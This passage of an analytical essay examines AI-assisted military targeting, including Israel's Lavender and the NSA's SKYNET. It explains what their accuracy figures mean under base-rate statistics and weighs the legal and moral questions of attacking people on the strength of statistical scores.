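Correlations have helped intelligence services too. The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan by using calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier, according to The Intercept (2015), which is otherwise very critical of the method. JINSA credits machine learning with making Israel's target folders more detailed, accurate and timely in 2021 than in 2014. It gives command posts and rocket launchers as examples of what the algorithms looked for, and these are easier to confirm than a person's membership of an armed group. RUSI also accepts that machine learning could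 in theory help analysts decide much more accurately.

Human analysts also infer from patterns, and they make terrible mistakes. In *Warriors and War Algorithms* (2020), the US Air Force officer John Thorne argues that software would help troops distinguish fighters from civilians. He cites the marine Lucas Kunce, whose team in Iraq or Afghanistan killed a man holding a shoe, thinking he was throwing a grenade. Kunce believes better tools might have prevented the killing. The Israeli officer B. made a related argument about Lavender, telling Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

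These are good reasons to compare the software with the people it would replace rather than with a perfect judge. But judging a man's loyalties from his phone records is a different task from recognising a shoe, and the bank's filter works under conditions that are hard to reproduce in a war.

First, the patterns have to stay stable. Thieves change their habits, but the bank's honest customers mostly keep shopping as before. In Gaza, the whole population's habits changed within days. Fighters who learn which behaviour attracts attention can also avoid that behaviour, while civilians who do not know this continue it.

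The bank's examples are also fairly representative, because customers report fraud of every kind when they read their statements. A military learns about fighters through its own surveillance, and if it discards the records of people it has cleared, it has few examples of the civilians who look most suspicious.

Finally, the bank learns how often it wrongly blocks cards because customers phone to complain, and their complaints become labels for the next round of training. A military is less likely to get this feedback, because someone killed by mistake cannot complain and their family has little chance of reaching the people who set the threshold. Viveros Álvarez adds that published success rates may mislead because some systems keep learning from new data, so a rate measured one month may not apply the next.

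Human judgement has the same three problems, since an analyst's experience also goes out of date and few analysts learn which of their targets were civilians. The software differs mainly in scale. An analyst's mistaken belief that men who change phones are fighters affects only the cases that analyst reviews, but a program that gives too much weight to new phones repeats the mistake for every resident who has one.

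How the military uses the score matters at least as much as how good the score is. Opinio Juris compares Lavender and the Gospel, at their best, to a specialised search engine that gives analysts somewhere to start. A mediocre score is good enough for that purpose, because a wrong name wastes some hours of an analyst's time. When the score is the last substantial check before a strike, the targeting is wrong as often as the software is.

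### Accuracy, precision and false positives

People use "accuracy" for several quantities, which can differ greatly when fighters are rare. An invented village has 1,000 people, ten of whom are fighters. A program marks 20 people, eight of them fighters, so it has marked 12 civilians and missed two fighters.

- Precision is the share of marked people who are fighters: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of civilians whom the program marks: 12 of 990, or 1.2%.
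- The detection rate is the share of fighters whom it marks: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of all people whom it classifies correctly: 986 of 1,000, or 98.6%.

A spokesman could truthfully call this program 98.6% accurate, although most of the people it marks are civilians. A program that marked nobody would be 99% accurate, because it would be right about all 990 civilians among the 1,000 people. The relevant figure for someone on the list is precision, the share of marked people who are not civilians.

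Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets in the population that the software searches. If the village had only one fighter and the same program still marked 1.2% of civilians, it would mark 12 civilians and at most one fighter. Its precision would fall from 40% to about 8% at best.

### What did "90%" mean in Gaza?

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people and that the military put its accuracy at 90%. They did not define "accuracy", and two interpretations of it lead to very different numbers.

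If 90% is the precision, the software identified 33,300 of the 37,000 people correctly and 3,700 incorrectly. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, reads the figures this way, writing that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified.

The other possibility is that the software classified 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians correctly. Lavender rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Suppose it rated 2.2 million, of whom 30,000 were fighters. It would then mark 27,000 fighters and 217,000 civilians, which is 10% of the remaining 2.17 million people. Only about 11% of the 244,000 people marked would be fighters.

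The number of fighters is uncertain. +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli intelligence database contained 47,653 names in May 2025. Its sources said the list came from captured Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents, which the journalists could not verify. The table includes a calculation with this higher figure.

| What "90%" stands for | Fighters in the population | People marked | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Precision |
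|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of marked people who are fighters | 33,300 or more | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Share of fighters and share of civilians classified correctly | 30,000 | 244,000 | 27,000 | 217,000 | 11% |
| Share of fighters and share of civilians classified correctly | 47,653 | 258,000 | 43,000 | 215,000 | 17% |

The length of the list shows that 90% was almost certainly meant as precision. A program that wrongly marked one civilian in ten would have produced around 250,000 names, nearly seven times as many as the officers reported. Even if the check for a male voice had removed every woman, more than 100,000 names would have remained. The test the officers described also estimates precision, since staff took a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had already selected and checked how many were affiliated with Hamas.

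A 90% accurate program was therefore not necessarily wrong about nearly everyone it marked. The calculation behind the argument that it must have been is correct, but it rests on an assumption that does not fit the list.

If Lavender's precision was 90% and the population included 47,653 fighters, it would have found about 70% of the fighters and wrongly marked about 0.17% of the civilians. That small false-positive rate amounts to 3,700 people because the software searched more than two million.

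### What the sample could not reveal

Even if the officers described the check correctly, it was a thin basis for approving tens of thousands of names.

Random sampling adds a little uncertainty. With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so a list of 37,000 could have contained between 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names.

The changing threshold creates much more uncertainty. B. said the military lowered it on days when it ran short of targets, and a test at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names with a precision of 90%, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, of whom only 60% were fighters. The whole list would have a precision of 76%, and 8,800 names would be wrong. The sources did not say how long the list was when staff took their sample.

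The 90% figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. According to Abraham, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff accepted such people as affiliated, some of the 90% were civilians. For example, if a tenth of the people counted as correct were policemen or clerks, the precision for fighters was 81%.

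The evidence the staff used to check the names also matters. Someone who reread the call records that had produced the score would probably have repeated many of the software's mistakes, whereas a captured membership roll would have been independent of Lavender's data. Abraham's sources said only that intelligence personnel checked the names "manually".

An average can also hide big differences between groups. An overall precision of 90% could mean 97% for people who appear in intercepted orders and 50% for people, like the ambulance driver, whose only suspicious feature is their contacts.

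Finally, the check covered people's identities but not their locations. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because phones had changed hands. If 90% of identifications are correct, and the identified man is carrying the phone 90% of the time, a strike finds a correctly identified fighter in only 81% of cases, provided the two errors are independent. None of these percentages include the relatives and neighbours who were in the house.

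The officers accepted the machine's average accuracy as good enough. One source said the protocol let them go ahead without being sure that the machine was right, because "you know that statistically it's fine". That may have been roughly true as a prediction about 37,000 people, but it gave the officers no way to tell which 3,700 were the mistakes.

### SKYNET and the journalist

Official error rates exist for an older American program of this kind. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides that agency analysts wrote in June 2012. The Intercept later published them from the files of the whistleblower Edward Snowden. The slides are too old to show how well current systems work, but they contain the details that are missing for Gaza.

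The analysts were looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They had records on about 55 million phones in Pakistan and knew of seven that belonged to couriers. For each phone they calculated 80 features of its owner's calls and travel. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explains that they tested the program by training it on six of the couriers and checking whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They repeated the test, leaving out a different courier each time.

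The analysts' first method compared every phone with the average courier. To identify half the couriers, it had to wrongly flag 20% of the ordinary phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, cut this to 0.18%. The analysts then lowered the rate to 0.008% by adding more phones to the training data, but they still missed half the couriers.

Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that 0.18% of 55 million phones is about 99,000. Even the lower rate corresponds to 4,400 phones. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, so the table shows the precision for two guesses at that number.

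| False-positive rate | Ordinary phones marked | Precision with 100 couriers | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1% | 10% |

SKYNET's false positive rate of 0.18% is almost the same as the 0.17% calculated above for Lavender. In Gaza, that rate is compatible with a precision of 90% because about one resident in 46 was on Israel's list of fighters. Couriers were so rare in Pakistan that the same rate would have meant at least 199 of every 200 marked phones belonged to someone who was not a courier.

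The error rates were unreliable. A miss rate of 50% measured on seven couriers depends on three or four people. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the statistician Patrick Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training. To get extra training data, analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This meant they chose the new examples partly for the behaviour that the program was supposed to discover.

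Still, 21 of the program's 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, while a random selection of 500 would have contained fewer than one. This helped convince the analysts that they were on the right track. But a phone can be under surveillance for many reasons, and The Intercept notes that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service.

Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and the presentation contains no evidence that he did. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) said the data appeared to reflect a journalist's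 normal contact with his sources.

Zaidan's job is a clear example of a confounder. Couriers and reporters both travel to militant areas and call militants, couriers to carry their messages and reporters to cover them. With only travel and call records, the program had little chance of telling the two apart. An analyst could have identified Zaidan as a reporter from his television work.

He was also on a US terrorism watch list before the program picked him out, so the analysts presented him as an example of what SKYNET could do. If the watch list entry was a mistake, the high score would have seemed to confirm it, although both were probably based on the same contacts.

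The documents do not show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. They are about which phones to put under surveillance, and the 99,000 is a calculation of what a threshold would produce, not a list of people to attack. In *Bureaucratic Agency*, Gerwitz (2016) called the headlines about thousands of innocent dead sensationalist and welcomed a Guardian article noting that the method was fairly normal for sifting data. The NSA refused to explain how it used the scores. Michael Hayden, its former director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but he was not speaking specifically of this program.

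Zaidan could at least deny the accusation, and well-known colleagues vouched for him. The blog emptywheel argues that the larger problem concerns the unidentified men US drones have killed. As long as nobody has to find out who they were, the agency cannot learn which of them were reporters.

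## Does the law of armed conflict allow an attack that rests on a statistical score?

The law of armed conflict has no specific rule about scores. A commander may attack people who belong to the enemy's forces or are taking part in the fighting. Resembling known fighters is not a separate ground for attack, so a score can only be evidence that a person falls into one of those two groups. Whether that evidence is good enough depends on how certain an attacker must be, a question on which states disagree, and on what else the attacker could have checked before the strike.

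### Which states the rules bind

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, France and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. These rules include the duties to distinguish fighters from civilians, verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm.

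*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) reports that the United States generally accepts the Protocol's targeting rules as customary law, but long made an exception for the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

The Protocol was written mainly for wars between states, and lawyers disagree about whether the fighting in Gaza is one. The disagreement makes little difference to the duty to verify targets, which Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers likely to be customary law whether or not a war is between states.

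### Whom may a commander attack?

In a war between two armies, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers at any time, even while they sleep. The main exceptions are the wounded, those who have surrendered, medics and chaplains. Everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian.

Members of armed groups are harder to identify than soldiers because they often wear no uniform and live among civilians. A soldier's status comes from his country's law. The Reiss Center on Law and Security points out that nothing equivalent exists for a member of an armed group, so states have to look at factors such as the functions a person performs. There are two grounds for attacking such a person.

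One ground for attacking a person is membership of an organised armed group. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC limited this ground to people with a "continuous combat function", meaning those whose regular job is to fight. A full-time recruiter or fundraiser would remain a civilian. The United States rejects this limit, as do Schmitt and Schauss, who think forces may attack any member of such a group, whatever their role.

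The dispute affects what a program would have to predict. A useful score would indicate that someone fights, on the ICRC's view, or just that he belongs to the armed wing, on the American view. The Israeli staff who reportedly checked Lavender's accuracy looked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is too broad for either standard.

The other ground is direct participation in hostilities. A civilian who takes part in the fighting loses protection from attack, but only "for such time" as he does so. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation.

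- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- Direct causation: the act brings about that harm in a single causal step, either by itself or as an integral part of a coordinated operation.
- Link to the conflict: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

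Firing a mortar clearly meets all three criteria. Schmitt and Schauss give the harder case of a man digging a hole beside a road, who may be about to plant a bomb. The guidance remains controversial. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) finds the link to the conflict especially hard to establish because it depends on what the person seems to intend.

The test for direct participation requires a causal link between a person's act and the harm that follows. A score is an inference from traces in the data to what might have produced them. Even when a man changes phones because he is a fighter who fears surveillance, changing phones does not kill anyone or destroy anything. To show direct participation, the military needs evidence of a harmful act, such as footage of him carrying shells to a mortar team. The score can at most help the military decide where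 to look for that evidence.

Timing is another obstacle. The ICRC counts preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it as part of direct participation in hostilities. A rating built from months of phone records cannot show that a civilian is doing any of these things now.

A military that uses scores will therefore usually rely on membership, which doesn't depend on what the person is doing at that moment. Resemblance can be evidence of membership. But in the ICRC's view the causal question still applies, because a continuous combat function consists of repeatedly taking a direct part in hostilities.

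Article 52 sets a separate test for buildings and other objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature, and a house used to store rockets qualifies by its use. A house does not obviously qualify just because a fighter sleeps in it. The fighter may be a lawful target there, but harm to his family, and ordinarily damage to the house, counts as civilian harm.

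Vestner notes that lawyers generally exclude purely political advantages from the definition. Israeli intelligence analysts described "power targets", which the military hit to put pressure on Hamas. Under this reading, the shock of destroying such a building would not make it a lawful target unless the building also contributed to military action.

### How certain must the attacker be?

Article 50 provides that in case of doubt a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines doubt.

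When the Protocol was being negotiated between 1974 and 1977, Belgium and Britain proposed keeping the presumption of civilian status until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected this. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that it did not settle how certain an attacker must be. They argue that attackers can't wait until all doubt is gone, because states have never fought that way.

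National standards vary widely, as Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows.

| Source of the standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | More information even if there is only slight doubt |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | No attack if there is substantial doubt |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

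Most military lawyers regard the ICRC's standard as unrealistic. The British standard is less strict than it appears, because the manual's rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

In July 2023, the United States changed its position on whether commanders must presume that people are civilians. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* had asserted that in customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". The Pentagon was concerned that a presumption would give the enemy more reason to hide among civilians. Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives (quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Articles of War, Lieber Institute).

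The revision tells commanders to presume civilian status but doesn't say how much information overcomes that presumption. One practitioner objected in Articles of War that almost every targeting decision involves some doubt, so a lawyer who tells a commander to presume civilian status must also explain what would overcome the presumption. Commentators in the same series disagreed about whether the change merely described existing US practice. The US Department of Defense stressed in its announcement that the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

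Under the manual, being a man of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for an attack. Israeli officers reportedly checked that the voice on a phone was male. Such a check can therefore remove some women from a list, but it adds almost nothing to the case for attacking the men.

### A sliding scale

Schmitt and Schauss think that looking for one fixed level of certainty is a mistake. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as a comparison in which an attack is justified only if

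value of the intended effect × chance of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × chance of causing it

An attack succeeds if the target is correctly identified, the weapon kills him and his death has the desired effect. It causes unintended harm if he is misidentified and the weapon kills him. A bomb is about as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter in the same room, so the chance that the weapon kills cancels out. If p is the chance that the man is a fighter, and v is the military value of killing a fighter like him divided by the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, the condition becomes p > 1/(1 + v).

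| Military value compared with the harm of a mistake (v) | Certainty needed (p) |
|---|---|
| One quarter | More than 80% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| Four times | More than 20% |

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, and the figures here are only illustrations. But the last row shows that if the suspected target is important enough, the comparison permits an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, which is very hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, avoids this by requiring that an attacker first reasonably believe, on evidence that clearly favours that conclusion, that the person is a lawful target. Above that minimum, Haque also demands more certainty for less important targets.

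Either version would require the most certainty for the least important fighters. Abraham's sources described the opposite practice in Gaza. They said officers had once built individual cases against senior commanders, but spent about 20 seconds on a junior suspect whom Lavender had marked.

### Why is there no percentage?

A fixed level of certainty would suit almost no real situation. If the law required 95% certainty, a soldier at a checkpoint could not fire at a truck that was probably carrying a bomb towards his unit. If it required 60%, staff with a week to investigate a man at home could stop once they thought he was slightly more likely than not to be a fighter. States also had a selfish reason to avoid a number, since vague rules leave their armed forces more freedom, as Vestner observes.

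In practice, a soldier who is "fairly sure" has not measured his certainty, and a court could not tell afterwards whether he had been 70% or 80% sure. The usual test is whether a reasonable commander, acting in good faith on the information available, would have attacked.

Software cannot work with open legal terms such as "reasonable". Vestner argues that armed forces will have to convert these terms into numbers to use AI, which he calls "objectivisation". When it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, he thinks an attack has to require at least 50% certainty that they are not, because below that they probably are one. He suggests 80% as a possible threshold and accepts that it could vary with the situation. Over time, he expects commanders to apply such numbers even when they decide without software.

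The law could improve if a state had to write down how sure it must be before an attack, such as an 80% chance of being right about the target. Its allies, courts and critics could then argue about the figure, which they can't do with a commander's private sense of being sure enough.

However, a threshold would be useful only if the score measured the probability that someone is a fighter. If a rating like Lavender's measures only how closely someone resembles known fighters, a state could set a strict threshold and apply it to a number that has little to do with that probability. Even if the average for a list is accurate, a commander still has to decide about a particular person on it.

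### One name on the list

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Wolf divides the use of targeting software into stages and argues that the duty applies at every stage, because an error at any one can undo careful work at the others. In 1999, the rules on which buildings were lawful targets did not protect the people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because NATO mistook the embassy for a different building and bombed it.

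Wolf uses press reports about Lavender as an illustration, without endorsing them. The ambulance driver from the invented town can be a second illustration. His chat group, new phone and new address gave him a score of 60%, above the 50% threshold.

**Legal qualification.** Before anyone searches the data, lawyers and commanders decide which class of people the forces may attack. If they choose members of the group's armed wing, the driver should be safe. If they choose everyone who works for the group, and the group runs the ambulance service, he becomes a target even if the software works perfectly. Wolf sees little sign that states use AI for this decision.

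The military then chooses a method for sorting the population, such as analysts alone or analysts with software. If the slower method marked fewer civilians, choosing it would be a possible precaution. Wolf stresses that using software is not necessarily the worse method.

Some features in a score are themselves the legal reason for the attack, such as carrying ammunition for the group. Others are proxies, which tend to accompany that reason. A uniform, for example, is a proxy for membership in an army, which is what makes soldiers lawful targets. Using proxies is therefore not unlawful in itself, but they must correlate closely enough with the legal reason.

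The driver's three features are weak proxies, and the software relies on their combination. Wolf imagines ten such features that each reveal little on their own, though nine out of ten people who have all ten are lawful targets. This is possible only if the features add different information. A fighter's brother may share his chat group, his address and many of his calls, and a program that treats these as separate clues would count the same family tie three times.

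Wolf's first precaution at this stage is to measure how often the combination is wrong. If it is wrong extremely often and the operators don't catch the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol forbids. At lower error rates, the military has to consider whether it can feasibly do better. Raising the threshold to 70% would spare the driver, but it would also spare the unidentified fighter with the same profile.

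The software classifies the driver as a target, and an operator confirms or rejects the proposal. The operator can reread some of the same data and ask whether the result looks right, but Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a complex calculation in the time available. The operator can also check new information. In Gaza this was reportedly the target's sex, which wouldn't help a male driver. A staff list or footage of him collecting casualties would help. Article 57 also requires checking whether the target has special protection, as medical workers do.

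A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform identifies and locates him at the same time. With software, these steps may be days apart, and either can go wrong without the other. If the operator mistakenly approves the driver, the military still has to find him, and his phone is another proxy, since someone else may be carrying it.

The law requires this checking only as far as it is feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that a precaution is feasible if the civilian lives it saves outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or fighters who escape. Halving the errors on a list where two names in ten are wrong spares one person in ten. On a list where one name in a hundred is wrong, it spares one in two hundred, so the military could more easily argue that a burdensome check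 wasn't worthwhile, provided it knew its error rate.

### Verifying the person at the address

Sari takes the stricter view that the military has to verify the specific person or object, not just the category, because the duty in Article 57 concerns "the objectives to be attacked". For example, although everyone agrees that rocket launchers are lawful targets, the attacker still has to establish that this object is a launcher and not a lorry.

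He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target meets the legal definition, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked. A score adds information, and testing a random sample of names helps in judging its reliability, but neither shows that the driver is a fighter or that he is the man in the house.

Courts have also required attacks to be judged case by case. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to judge attacks by the general character of the area where they took place. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required information "which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activity of a civilian accused of taking part in the fighting. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but its own court set this standard. Denmark's military manual calls for several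 types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other. Under the manual, a target's place on an approved list does not prove that the duty has been met.

Writing about autonomous weapons, Sari disagrees with the ICRC's view that legal judgements "cannot be delegated to machine processes". He argues that when an operator launches a weapon that will find its own target, no specific target exists yet for the operator to verify. If only a human could verify targets, every autonomous weapon would be illegal, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept. Sari therefore thinks a machine may perform parts of the duty to verify targets if it performs them well enough. Where people can perform those parts more reliably and it is feasible for them to do so, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires their involvement.

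His examples suggest where a machine might do it well enough. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area and dives at enemy air-defence radars when they transmit. The radar signal comes from the activity that makes the object a target. Other weapons rely on learned visual features, which are less direct evidence. A person's call records are less direct still, because they contain no signal that only fighters produce.

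### Can software weigh civilian deaths?

Once the target is verified, Article 57 forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. US planners already use computer models for part of this assessment, to estimate the damage from a weapon and how many civilians it may injure or kill. These estimates depend on factors such as blast effects and how many people live in a building, and better data can improve them.

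Judging whether the harm is excessive is different, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Vestner cites researchers who have built a model that assigns numerical weights to civilian lives and to gains such as captured ground or disrupted enemy activity, multiplies these weights by the probabilities, and compares the totals. Vestner treats this as a clear example of how the rule can become objective.

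The model could make decisions more consistent, since two officers with the same facts would get the same answer. But that answer depends on weights that somebody has to choose. If an official sets the value of a civilian life too low, the software will apply that mistake to every strike. The US manual cautions that the comparison does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis. Sari reports near-universal agreement that the rule is among the hardest to apply, and that current AI cannot make the value judgements it requires.

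For autonomous weapons, he suggests handing the decision back to a person, which takes time, or programming the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects civilians nearby. The second option avoids the judgement, but such a weapon would be of little use in a city.

Any mistake about the target also carries over into the proportionality calculation. If the software has wrongly marked the ambulance driver as a fighter, the estimate counts his wife and children as civilian harm and his own death as the military advantage. Even a careful assessment cannot correct this, because it assumes he is a fighter.

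### Which patterns can justify an attack?

The legal debate about attacking people because they fit a pattern began with US drone strikes. In his 2013 article *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined the signatures the United States had reportedly used and asked, for each one, whether a person who really fitted the pattern would be a lawful target. The table shows some of his results.

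| Signature | Heller's assessment | What the pattern indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Handling explosives or transporting weapons | Legally adequate | Conduct that contributes to attacks |
| Armed men travelling towards the fighting | Possibly adequate | Possible fighters, depending on who they are and what they intend |
| Men of military age in an area of militant activity | Inadequate | Sex, age and location |
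| Keeping company with known militants | Inadequate | Whom someone knows |

Even when a signature is adequate, the attacker needs evidence that the person fits it. A drone crew may think it sees men loading weapons when they are loading pipes. An inadequate signature, such as living near militants or talking to them, cannot justify an attack even if the crew is right about what it sees, because civilians may lawfully do both.

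Most of the features that Sariel listed, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant, belong in the last row of the table. Defenders of scoring can answer that the software combines hundreds of features to estimate whether someone is a member, which is a lawful ground for attack, and that nobody proposes to attack people just for being in a chat group. This is a fair answer, and Heller's categories do not refute it. But it depends on the quality of the estimate, and the software still has to distinguish fighters from the relatives, shopkeepers and drivers who share their contacts and habits.

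Vestner expects militaries to program scenarios for direct participation as well, so that software infers it from observable behaviour. He compares this to signature strikes. Heller's distinction would be a useful test for these scenarios. A scenario that describes an attack under way, such as a group aiming a mortar, could pass, but one that describes a social circle could not.

### Ordinary intelligence, a lead or an unlawful method?

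Some lawyers regard a score as ordinary intelligence. Michael Schmitt, whom Wolf cites, points out that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually more slowly and less thoroughly. Intelligence has always involved inference from incomplete signs, and the law does not rank an informer's tip above a calculation. This view seems right but incomplete, because attackers also have to judge how reliable ordinary intelligence is. An officer who would ask how an informer knows something should also ask what a score is based on. If nobody can tell him what the score measures or how often people with that score turn out to be civilians, he has no basis for relying on it.

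Others would allow a score only to start an inquiry. No article of the Protocol contains such a rule, and it would be too strict for some cases. If software recognises a launcher that is about to fire at a town, a commander may have no time for a second source. But when software has marked people because of their contacts, the duty of verification usually leads to the same result as the rule. Attacking a junior suspect whom the military tracks until he goes home is rarely urgent. Staff could look for an intercepted order, a membership record or footage of him with a weapon, which would mostly take staff time. A large number of names does not by itself make those checks infeasible, particularly when the military chose the threshold that produced the names.

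The presumption of civilian status does not make it unlawful in itself to score people for attack, because the presumption restricts attacks and giving someone a number is not an attack. Supporters of the most radical view, that such scoring is always unlawful, can argue that a program that rates a whole population treats everyone as a possible target. But a military could also use scores to protect people, for example by flagging approved targets whose data look more like a medic's. The argument against scoring is much stronger when a particular system makes errors so often that strikes based on it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians.

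The legality of the strikes in Gaza therefore depends on disputed facts. If an analyst independently examined each target, as the Israeli military maintains, Lavender's rating was one piece of intelligence among several, and using it broke no rule. If officers approved junior suspects after checking only for a male voice, as Abraham's sources described, they omitted precautions that were probably feasible, and those attacks would have breached the duty to verify even when the man turned out to be a fighter.

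## Is it wrong to kill someone on statistical evidence?

A strike can be lawful and still wrong the person it kills. Suppose 95% of the people on a military's list are fighters, staff have tested the list properly, and the commander who uses it acts in good faith. One of the names belongs to a baker who is not a fighter but has cousins who are. If the military kills him, has it wronged him, or was he only unlucky? Philosophers have argued about a courtroom version of this question since the 1970s.

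### The gatecrashers and the cab

L. J. Cohen devised the gatecrasher case in 1977. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) describe a version in which 1,000 people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there, and the court knows nothing else about him. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, yet most people think the court should not find against him. Courts accept testimony from eyewitnesses, even though they are wrong far more than 1% of the time.

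In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) describes a weaving taxi that makes Mrs Smith swerve into a parked car at night. Mrs Smith could not see the taxi's colour, but six out of ten cabs in town belong to a company called Red Cab. That makes it 60% likely that a red cab caused the crash, which is enough for a civil court if only probability counts. Most people are still uneasy about making Red Cab pay, and Thomson looks for the explanation in what caused the evidence.

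They would be less uneasy if a witness said the cab looked red, because a red cab would explain what he saw. Evidence can also be about the cause of the accident. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, that would explain why one of them was weaving. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with the crash.

Thomson suspects that people who ask for "individualized" evidence mean evidence with this causal connection. She does not think such evidence is always more reliable, since a witness can be wrong more often than a statistic. But a court that rules on market share alone is right only by luck, and in her view it needs something closer to a guarantee. A higher probability does not help. If two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him, there is a 95% chance that the first man fired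 it. Thomson expects readers to be just as uncomfortable about convicting the first man of murder.

She does not object to statistical evidence in itself. If people of one race make up a far smaller share of a firm's staff than of the local population, this is evidence that the firm intends to discriminate, and that intention would also explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

Enoch and his co-authors propose a different test, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who reads the winning lottery numbers in a newspaper and concludes that her ticket lost has a sensitive belief, because the paper would probably have printed her numbers if she had won. Someone who relies only on odds of a million to one does not, because she would believe her ticket had lost even if it had won. The case against John fails the test,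 because the evidence would be identical if he were one of the ten who paid.

### A man marked because of his contacts

Suppose that software marks a man because he talks on the phone to a known fighter every evening. On Thomson's account, it matters why they talk. If the fighter is his commander passing on orders, the man's membership explains the calls, but if the fighter is his brother, they would talk anyway. Thomson notes that Mrs Smith's testimony is individualised evidence that a cab caused her accident, but not that a red cab did. Similarly, the call records are individualised evidence that the man knows a fighter, but not that he is one.

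The sensitivity test is harder to apply, because it depends on how the software would have scored the marked man if he had never joined the group. He would still have had the same brother and lived on the same street, so the software might well have marked him anyway. If Lavender's precision was 90%, it wrongly marked only about 0.17% of civilians, so a typical civilian would have had a low score. By that measure a score does much better than the evidence against John, which would convict everyone in the stadium, but the marked man would not have been a typical civilian.

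The table applies this comparison to four invented pieces of evidence.

| Evidence against the man | Likely explanation | Would it probably exist if he were a civilian? |
|---|---|---|
| An intercepted order telling him to move rockets | The group gives him orders | No |
| Footage of him driving away from a launch site just after a launch | He took part, or he lives nearby | Probably not, unless he lives nearby |
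| Nightly calls to a fighter who is his brother | They are family | Yes |
| A home in a district where one man in ten is a fighter | He grew up there | Yes |

### The argument, premise by premise

The moral case against correlation-based targeting uses the idea of liability to attack. A person is liable if he has lost the usual right not to be attacked.

1. Deliberately killing a person in war is justified only if that person is liable to attack.
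2. Whether a person is liable depends on what that person does or is.
3. Resemblance to known fighters does not track what a person does or is.
4. Therefore resemblance alone cannot justify killing someone.

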